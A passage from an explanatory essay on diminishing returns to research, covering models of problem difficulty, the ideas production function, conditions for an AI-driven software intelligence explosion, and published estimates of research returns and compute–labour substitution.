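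These figures also assume that someone can recognise the best attempt. If scores and true quality are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, picking the attempt with the highest score yields only half the gain in quality that picking the best attempt would. This matters for safety research, where the available tests are often poor guides to what people care about.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses the same mathematics to explain why US inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, in 1950 and in 1985, although the number of researchers had grown enormously. It models research as sampling new production techniques, with a patent for each one that beats the best so far. If K is the number of past samples, the chance that a new one earns a patent is about 1/K. When K grows exponentially, the increase in samples per year offsets the falling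 chance of success, so the number of patents per year stays constant.

Productivity grew steadily over the same period, so the average patent must have raised it by a constant percentage. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, shows that this requires the efficiency of new techniques to follow a Pareto distribution. If the chance that a new technique's efficiency exceeds x falls as 1/x^β, productivity grows at 1/β times the growth rate of the research stock K. With β = 2, a research stock growing at 4 percent a year raises productivity by 2 percent a year.

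Kortum's setup also yields the logarithmic law when progress is measured by the number of record-breaking attempts. The expected number of records in N attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, which is close to ln N + 0.58 whatever the distribution of scores. A thousand attempts produce about 7.5 records, and ten thousand produce about 9.8. Someone who counts breakthroughs will therefore find logarithmic returns, even in a field where the value of the best result grows as a power of effort.

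Later data fit Kortum's model less well. Jones reports that US patents reached 390,000 in 2019, of which 186,000 were of US origin. In Kortum's model, the rise in patenting would imply an eightfold rise in economic growth, which did not happen. Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, but a text-based measure of breakthrough patents also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

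Jones proposes that ideas are combinations of ingredients. N ingredients allow 2^N combinations. If researchers can evaluate them all and their scores follow an exponential distribution, the best score grows in proportion to ln(2^N), and therefore to N. Each new ingredient then helps as much as the last, even without a Pareto tail. Most combinations are useless, but Jones suggests that people may be able to dismiss bad ones quickly, as chess grandmasters dismiss bad moves. If they can't, the work of checking also grows exponentially and the advantage disappears.

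Very heavy tails also make adding up results similar to taking the best one, since a single result then supplies most of the total. Cotton-Barratt therefore excludes such fields from the logarithmic law and suggests treating the one huge discovery as a single problem of unknown difficulty.

### When success requires every result

Some goals require several results at once. Suppose a safeguard needs k results, each with a difficulty spread log-uniformly from 1 to 1,000 researcher-years and independent of the others. If a programme spends z researcher-years on each, the chance that it gets all of them is

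P = (ln z / ln 1,000)^k

When only one problem must be solved (k = 1), returns diminish from the start. For larger k, they rise at first, because solving one problem is worth nothing until the others are solved too, and early on they probably aren't. The gain from another researcher-year on each problem peaks when ln z = k − 1, where z is the number of researcher-years spent on each problem. With k = 5, the peak is at z = e⁴, or about 55 researcher-years per problem.

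| Researcher-years per problem | Chance of solving one given problem | Chance of solving all five | Gain from one more year on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 0.4% | 0.09 points |
| 55 | 58% | 6.6% | 0.15 points |
| 100 | 67% | 13% | 0.14 points |
| 300 | 83% | 38% | 0.11 points |
| 900 | 98% | 93% | 0.08 points |

A programme with 50 researcher-years to divide among the five problems has a 0.4 percent chance of success. Ten times the budget gives it 32 times the chance. With eight or more required results, returns rise over the whole range. (A programme could do better than this by moving people from solved problems to unsolved ones.)

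If any one of the five results were enough, 10 researcher-years on each would give an 87 percent chance of success, and more spending would add little. Two forecasters who agree on how hard each problem is could still disagree about the value of extra funding if one thinks the safeguard needs all five results and the other thinks any one would do.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the logic of joint requirements to AI models that carry out long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, that improvement would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

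### Independence and the range of difficulty

These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the five required problems were equally hard because they shared an underlying obstacle, 55 researcher-years on each would give a 58 percent chance of solving all five instead of 6.6 percent. Returns would also diminish from the first year. But when only the best attempt counts, shared causes reduce the gain from extra attempts. If three quarters of the variance in normally distributed scores comes from something common to every attempt, the gain from taking the best of N is half as large.

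Uncertainty about a problem's difficulty also makes attempts on it dependent on one another, even when each is a fresh try. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone brainstorming approaches to a problem. A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, so each failure should lower the person's confidence in the approaches they haven't tried.

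Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, measured a version of this effect in repeated attempts by small language models at 128 mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averaged over all the problems, however, the failure rate fell only as a power of k, because a few very hard problems accounted for most of the remaining failures.

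In one of their theoretical cases, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so it is still 10 percent after nine attempts. If p were 0.5 for every problem, the failure rate after nine attempts would be 0.2 percent.

If we measure effort in attempts, a failure rate that falls as k^(−b) is equivalent to a Pareto distribution of difficulty with α = b. The results of Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore better evidence for Cotton-Barratt's Pareto model than the conjectures are, because the researchers know exactly how many attempts the models made. But the problems had known answers, and the difficulty of open research questions may be distributed differently.

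In most applications, the range of difficulty is a guess. If the upper limit were a million researcher-years instead of a thousand, each doubling of work would add 5 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem instead of 10. An extra year after 10 years of work would still add ten times as much as an extra year after 100. Comparisons between stages of the same problem are therefore more reliable than estimates of the chance of solving it.

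A problem may also have no solution. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation, which might be physically impossible. If the original problem has a 20 percent chance of being impossible, each doubling of researcher-years adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 10. After 100 researcher-years without success, the chance that the problem is impossible rises to 43 percent.

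Partial knowledge also changes the shape of the curve. If the task includes a routine part that takes 1,000 researcher-years, nobody can finish it with less effort, even if the rest goes quickly. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that level. Cotton-Barratt intends the log-uniform model for people who would put a probability of no more than about 30 percent on any tenfold range of difficulty.

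Being too certain about a problem's difficulty is the opposite mistake. Suppose a planner believes that a problem takes exactly 100 researcher-years and that others will spend 95. Ten more researcher-years then appear to turn certain failure into certain success. Under the log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000, they raise the probability of success by 1.4 percentage points.

### Reasoning that beats the logarithm

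AI systems can often improve an answer by spending more computing power on reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that in OpenAI's early results for its o1 model, accuracy on contest mathematics rose in a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Running a model repeatedly and keeping any correct answer produced similar lines on several benchmarks, at least between about 20 and 80 percent accuracy. A straight line on such a chart therefore cannot show that a model is doing anything more sophisticated than repeated guessing.

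A better method can make the line steeper. A simple chess program that considers thirty possible moves at each turn needs thirty times as much compute to look one turn further ahead. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, can halve the exponent, so each further turn needs about 5.5 times as much compute. Search depth still grows logarithmically with compute, but the same proportional increase in compute adds twice as many turns.

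*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of finding which of two points in a network is connected to a starting point. In one version, the network consists of two separate paths of length L. A procedure that follows the links one at a time always succeeds within L − 1 steps. A procedure that stops before about half that many steps has exactly a 50 percent chance of being right, so taking a majority vote among any number of short attempts doesn't help.

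In another version, the path passes through d junctions, and a short attempt has to guess the quicker way at each. In the paper's simplified model of reasoning, the number of short attempts needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with d, while the length of a single successful attempt grows only in proportion to d. Doubling the number of short attempts therefore lets the system handle a fixed number of extra junctions, whereas doubling the length of one attempt doubles the number of junctions it can handle. Long attempts use more compute per step in today's language models, whose total compute can grow with the square of the length. Even then, the number of junctions would grow with the square root of compute, which is much faster than the logarithmic growth from adding short attempts.

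Mirtaheri and colleagues found a large advantage for longer reasoning in experiments too, both with small models trained on the task and with an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports a similar result for executing long tasks. Majority voting among parallel answers from a Gemma 3 model helped only slightly and did not match step-by-step reasoning that used the same number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes).

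On ordinary mathematics problems, making several parallel attempts can work better than extending a single one. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave small reasoning models a budget of 16,000 tokens per problem. Spending it on parallel attempts produced about 22 percent more accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to keep thinking, which sometimes made its answers worse. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) attributes many such failures to models returning to the same answers instead of exploring new ones.

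In the network problem, each step along the path reveals a link that the next step needs, whereas a model that keeps reconsidering a finished answer may learn nothing new. Longer reasoning can improve results faster than logarithmically only while its steps keep producing information that later steps can use. In much of research, that information has to come from experiments rather than further thought.

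## The equation for producing ideas

Most forecasts of AI progress don't model research problems one by one. They use a single equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the research stock and R is the research input. In work on AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given level of capability halves. For example, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose by the same factor.

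A growth rate of 0.1 means that A grows by 10 percent a year. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The duplication exponent λ represents crowding. If λ is 0.6, doubling the input raises the growth rate by 52 percent instead of 100 percent. The difficulty exponent β represents depletion. If β is 0.4, doubling A lowers the growth rate by 24 percent for the same input, because researchers have already made the easier improvements.

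Many papers write the equation in terms of the absolute amount added each year, δ × R^λ × A^φ, where φ = 1 − β. If β is 0.4, φ is 0.6, and doubling A raises the yearly addition by 52 percent. But the next doubling needs an addition twice as large, so the growth rate falls by 24 percent. Proportional progress gets easier as A grows only if φ is above 1.

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. In 1995 Charles Jones objected that research workforces had expanded enormously without any such effect. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the same pattern in the leading economies over more than a century. A positive β can explain this pattern, because a growing workforce then only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

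The equation is closely related to Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic law. If λ is 1, A^β eventually rises in proportion to the total research effort so far, so each doubling of that effort adds the same number of doublings to A. The logarithmic law gives the same result for fields where the benefits of breakthroughs multiply.

### Steady growth in research input

Suppose research input grows at a constant rate g_R, and call the growth rate of the stock g_A. Then R^λ grows at λ × g_R while A^(−β) shrinks at β × g_A. The growth rate of A stays constant only if these cancel out:

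g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

If A grows faster than this rate, difficulty rises faster than input can compensate and growth slows, while slower growth in A speeds up. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns to research, r, are 1.5, so input that grows by 10 percent a year makes A grow by 15 percent a year.

A one-off doubling of input on top of this trend raises the growth rate by 52 percent at first. As A rises above its old path, further improvements get harder and growth returns to 15 percent. In the long run, A is 2.8 times (2^1.5) as high as it would otherwise have been.

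While input grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative input produces r doublings of A. If the number of people working stays constant, crowding gets no worse, and each doubling of cumulative input eventually produces 1/β doublings of A, or 2.5 in this example.

Data from a period of steady growth determine only the ratio r = λ/β, and Trammell and Korinek point out that this ratio cannot show whether both exponents are high or both are low. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04, A would also grow by 15 percent a year, but a sudden doubling of input would raise the growth rate by 4 percent instead of 52.

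### When AI does the research

Research progress can speed up further progress if AI systems do the research and better software lets the same chips run more of them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AIs that each write one paper a month. A single AI takes two months to write the two papers needed to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

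If the number of papers instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how to put this loop into the equation. If AI does all the research, the input is the available compute C multiplied by efficiency A. Replacing R with C × A gives

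growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, growth accelerates if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is greater than β), slows if r is below 1, and stays constant if r equals 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent on A is 0.2. Each doubling of A therefore raises the growth rate by 15 percent, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The table compares this case with two others. In all three, β = 0.4 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

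| Doubling of A | Fixed human input | AI research, λ = 0.3 (r = 0.75) | AI research, λ = 0.6 (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 15.8 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 20.9 | 13.8 | 9.1 |
| 6th | 48 | 17 | 6 |
| 11th | 192 | 24 | 3 |

In the last column, the first ten doublings take about 70 months and multiply A by a thousand. The infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the next 23 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The equation may still describe much of the rise before some limit slows it.

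The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the rate of acceleration depends on λ − β. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04, r is still 1.5, yet each doubling takes 0.99 times as long as the last. Forethought's projections ignore crowding, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With r = 3, each doubling then takes 63 percent as long as the one before, compared with 76 percent if λ is 0.6. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the main example. It exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β, but the two numbers are not comparable.)

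Automation can have a large effect even when r is below 1. If research is automated and compute keeps growing at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r/(1 − r) times that rate. In Trammell and Korinek's example, r is 1/3, and automating research raises long-run growth from one third to one half of the outside input's growth rate. With r = 0.75, it would rise from three quarters of that rate to three times it.

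The threshold of 1 also depends on the assumption that a 1 percent rise in A adds 1 percent to research input. While people still do part of the work, it may add less. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. In their model, progress accelerates if

r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to A) > 1

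Suppose the last two elasticities multiply to 0.5, so that a 1 percent rise in efficiency produces only 0.5 percent more research effort. Then r = 1.5 gives a product of 0.75 and progress slows. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

### Labour and computing power

Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and AI experiments use compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build the research input from research compute K and labour L:

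R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. If the relative price of labour doubles, the company uses four times as much compute per worker when σ is 2, but only 41 percent more when σ is 0.5. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

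Suppose a company has one unit of each input, weights them equally and then adds only labour.

| Units of labour | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, extra labour alone can't more than double the research input, because researchers end up waiting for experiments. A similar ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1. When σ is 1 or more, extra labour always helps, although less than extra labour and compute together.

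This changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI labour grows but compute does not. If σ is above 1, growth eventually accelerates when r exceeds 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, growth accelerates only if r × (1 − γ) exceeds 1. With equal weights and r = 1.5, that product is 0.75, so each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last.

If σ is below 1, sustained acceleration requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to produce an explosion. AI labour could still speed up research for a while if labour had been the scarcer input.

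There are arguments for σ being either above or below 1. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, which suggests that labour can replace compute. But someone eventually has to test an idea at scale, which requires compute.

Whitfill and Wu represent the second argument by replacing research compute in the formula with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. That number doesn't change if the company uses ten times as much compute for research but also trains models ten times as large. Their estimates of σ are above 1 with one version of the formula and below 1 with the other.

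### Several fields that help one another

AI research also depends on progress elsewhere, especially in chip design. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In the model, higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

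Suppose software and chip design each have λ = 0.6 and β = 1, so r is 0.6 in both. If AI automated only one of the fields, its progress would slow. But the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If both rise by 1 percent, research input rises by 2 percent in each field. This adds 1.2 percent to each field's growth rate, while greater difficulty removes 1 percent. Growth therefore accelerates even though neither field could sustain it alone. (The example ignores the time it takes to manufacture the new chips.)

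Growth in two fields like these accelerates if their values of r add up to more than 1. Larger networks require a matrix, where each entry is the percentage by which one field's yearly progress, in absolute terms, rises when another field's stock grows by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the loops reinforce growth, is above 1. In the example, all four entries are 0.6 and the largest eigenvalue is 1.2.

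Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result if further tasks were automated fast enough.

The economic loop can also operate within one company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI brings in revenue, which buys more compute for training the next model. If this loop were strong enough, progress could accelerate without better algorithms, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

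### Efficiency and capability

A model that treats research input as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model also implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one, even if the weak AI cannot do some of the work at all.

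Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks, which includes doing a task better with the same compute. People must do the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so a surplus of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another.

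The table shows the total research capacity, measured in researchers, of a hypothetical company with different amounts of AI labour. The company has 100 human researchers and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10,000 researchers | AI labour worth 20,000 researchers | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 396 | 398 | 400 |
| 90% | 5,525 | 7,117 | 10,000 |
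| 99% | 10,100 | 19,998 | 1,000,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, doubling its efficiency barely increases capacity because the human researchers cannot keep up with the other half. When it can do 99 percent, doubling its efficiency almost doubles capacity. But in the 10,000-researcher column, capacity at 99 percent is already 10,100, the sum of all human and AI labour, so enabling AI to do the last 1 percent of tasks would add nothing.

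An explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Let a 1 percent rise in A increase efficiency by η percent and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Tadepalli's two conditions are

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The smaller of the two returns determines what happens in the long run, so rapid progress on one side cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

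With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, η = 1 and σ = 0.5, the efficiency returns are 1.5. The capability returns are 3μ, so they exceed 1 only if μ is greater than a third, which means each doubling of A must remove at least 21 percent of the tasks that only people can do. If μ were 0.2, the capability returns would be 0.6 and progress would eventually slow, although a model that included only efficiency would predict an explosion.

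In Tadepalli's model, AI never becomes able to do every research task, but an explosion is still possible if the share left to humans shrinks quickly enough. Forethought's model starts from full automation, so it cannot show whether progress before that point is fast enough. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or for training new models.

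### Significance and order

All these models measure an advance by the percentage it adds to a stock. Twenty-four improvements of 3 percent each roughly double A, and so does one discovery that doubles efficiency. The equation predicts the same progress for the next year in both cases, even if the discovery opened a new line of research and the small improvements used up an old one. Forethought measures new abilities on the same scale, counting one as a doubling if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would.

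Like the benchmark indices, the percentages depend on the choice of scale. If a modeller replaced A with A², r would rise from 1.5 to 3 without any change in the world. Research input would then grow with the square root of the new measure, which would halve the other factor in Cunningham and colleagues' product, so the product would stay at 1.5. An r of 3 is therefore stronger evidence for an explosion than an r of 1.5 only if both studies use the same measure of A.

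A single stock can also hide a component that isn't improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that both use compute, where AI helps improve only one. If each process initially uses half the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Even reducing its compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stall, and estimates based on the fast period would overstate long-run returns.

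Rapid growth in A may not spread to other abilities either. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, but much less at other economically valuable tasks.

The equation also allows any pace of progress, given enough input, though crowding makes the required input grow faster than the pace. With λ = 0.6, going ten times as fast takes 46 times the input, and going a hundred times as fast takes about 2,150 times. Trammell's robot factory challenges the assumption that enough input can achieve any pace.

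The equation also doesn't require any particular result, because difficulty depends on how much researchers have discovered, regardless of what it is. For example, a safeguard might need a lie detector and then a correction method that nobody can design without the detector. Safety researchers could double their stock of ideas through unrelated improvements and be no closer to either. Forecasters who assume that the safeguard will arrive when the stock reaches a certain level are therefore assuming that researchers will have found both by then.

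Finally, the equation has no delays, so an improvement in AI speeds up research the moment someone finds it. In practice, many improvements help only after a company has trained a new model. Ord calls the time taken by one pass through the loop the generation time. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, A stays finite at every date, however much each generation improves on the last.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. In the worked example, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If a new generation took at least six months, each generation would have to be about four times as efficient as the one before to keep up that pace.

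## Estimates of how fast AI research gets harder

The equation for producing ideas predicts either a software intelligence explosion or a slowdown, depending on the values of λ and β. Economists estimate these exponents by comparing the growth of some measure of progress with the growth of the effort behind it. The simplest method, which assumes steady growth, estimates r by dividing the growth rate of the research stock by the growth rate of the research input.

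### Research productivity in the United States

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured progress in the whole US economy by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They estimated research input, roughly the number of researchers, by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men.

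Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, so r was about 0.27. Research input rose nearly thirtyfold, while productivity rose to only two and a half times its starting level. The economists' own method gives an r of 0.32 and, because they assumed no crowding (λ = 1), a β of about 3.1. With that β, each time productivity doubles, the growth that a given number of researchers can produce falls by a factor of almost nine.

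Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that they constrain r much more tightly than either exponent. Input and productivity rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The best fit had λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. Their ratio, r, was 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06 assuming λ is positive.

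Even that assumption has little support in the data. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference to productivity. Few people would believe that, but the number of researchers may be a poor measure of the relevant research. Bloom and his co-authors ran into this problem when they considered studying the falling price of light. They gave up because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they didn't know how to count it.

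Two reviews by Neves and Sequeira, both cited in the survey by Erdil and colleagues, suggest that crowding matters. The 2018 review found weakly diminishing returns to a growing stock of ideas, and the 2020 review found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input. If crowding is strong, a β of 3.1 is too high. With r still at 0.32, a λ of 0.3 would imply a β of about 0.9.

### Chess programs and other software

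Erdil and colleagues had better data for Stockfish, the chess program. They converted its rating gains into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling. They measured input by the number of tests that developers completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. Input and efficiency moved together less closely than in the national data, so they could estimate both exponents. They found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. So r is probably below 1, but the data don't exclude a value slightly above 1.

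The simple ratio gives an r of 2.4 for Stockfish, whose efficiency grew by 55 percent a year while the number of tests grew by 23 percent. This estimate is much too high, because the ratio is reliable only once growth has settled down. The fitted exponents imply that efficiency growth would eventually fall to about 19 percent a year, so Stockfish was still in an early period of unusually fast progress. They also imply that automated chess research would slow down, whereas the simple ratio implies that it would accelerate.

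The fitted values have problems too. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress partly affects input. The number of tests also depends on computing power as well as labour, so the result may not apply to a company that adds only AI researchers.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field. They started from a very broad prior, with a 90 percent chance that r was between 0.03 and 37, and updated it using each field's rate and the number of people publishing papers in that field.

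| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

SAT solvers have the highest r despite their modest pace of improvement, because the number of authors grew by only about 8 percent a year, compared with roughly 90 percent in computer vision. The doubling time for SAT solvers is very rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a paper's finding that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware.

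### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the simple ratio to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They started from two measures of progress in language models. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, and the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. The training figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, while the cost figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency.

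Comparing this kind of evidence with the growth in the number of researchers gave an r between 1 and 4. In other AI fields, the time for efficiency to double ranged from 25 days for a system that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for training image recognition. Outside AI, nearly half of all families of algorithms had seen almost no efficiency gains on large problems in several decades. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that fast progress in software will continue.

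Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. For their simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they assumed that software and compute each accounted for half of recent AI progress.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was 1.89, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields both included values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and argue for experiments instead.

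*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also uses these estimates to forecast how quickly AI progress could speed up. It averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, if AI does all the research and nothing else limits progress, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

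A λ of 1.4 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, which implies that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. A similar analysis by Erdil and colleagues also found a median λ of 1.4 for computer vision, but the 90 percent interval ran from 0.3 to 6, so the data hardly constrain it. The table keeps r at 1.39, as in the calculation by Chan, Winter and colleagues, and changes only λ and β.

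| λ | β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 76% | 1.4 years |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 89% | 3.1 years |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 94% | 6.0 years |

We cannot tell from steady past growth which row is right. Someone who accepts this value of r should expect acceleration, but reaching a tenfold speed-up could plausibly take one year or six.

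### Replacing computing power with labour

The elasticity of substitution σ is just as uncertain. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If each were of little use without the other, the companies would have spent a growing share of their research budgets on researchers. They didn't, which suggests that compute and researchers can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

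The result reverses if we count experiments near the size of a company's largest models instead of raw compute. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, but companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on them. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

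Whitfill and Wu find the version with experiments more plausible, but it is more vulnerable to a weakness in their data. They had to infer research compute by assuming that every company, in every year, had the same ratio of research to training spending as OpenAI in 2024. This is close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

Even if σ is below 1, the maximum speed-up depends heavily on its exact value. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about thirtyfold if σ is 0.83, compressing a decade of progress into four months. The limit was twofold in the example with σ = 0.5 and equal weights.

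Models of AI-driven growth often use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which come from data on labour and capital in the wider economy. Tadepalli reports that no direct estimate exists for AI and human labour in research. In the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1, the r needed for growth to accelerate with compute fixed depends on the weight on compute. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, r would have to exceed 3, which is far above most of the central estimates for AI.

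### Calibrations from 2026

In a simulation, Davidson and colleagues found that automation could lead to infinite growth within six years. They used a growth rate of 110 percent a year for the number of software researchers. Tadepalli points out that this figure comes from fitting the model rather than counting people. Staff numbers at AI laboratories grew by about 140 percent a year, and using that rate instead would lower a simple estimate of r by about 15 percent.

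Tadepalli's own calibration checks separately whether efficiency and capability are improving fast enough for an explosion. To calculate the returns for efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by that of research staff, whose numbers grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. There is no agreed measure of efficiency growth, so Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four, with half the weight on the cost of running models and a sixth on each of the others.

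| Measure of efficiency | Yearly improvement | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to answer graduate-level science questions, inferred from prices | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |
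| Weighted average | 2.5 times | 1.07 |

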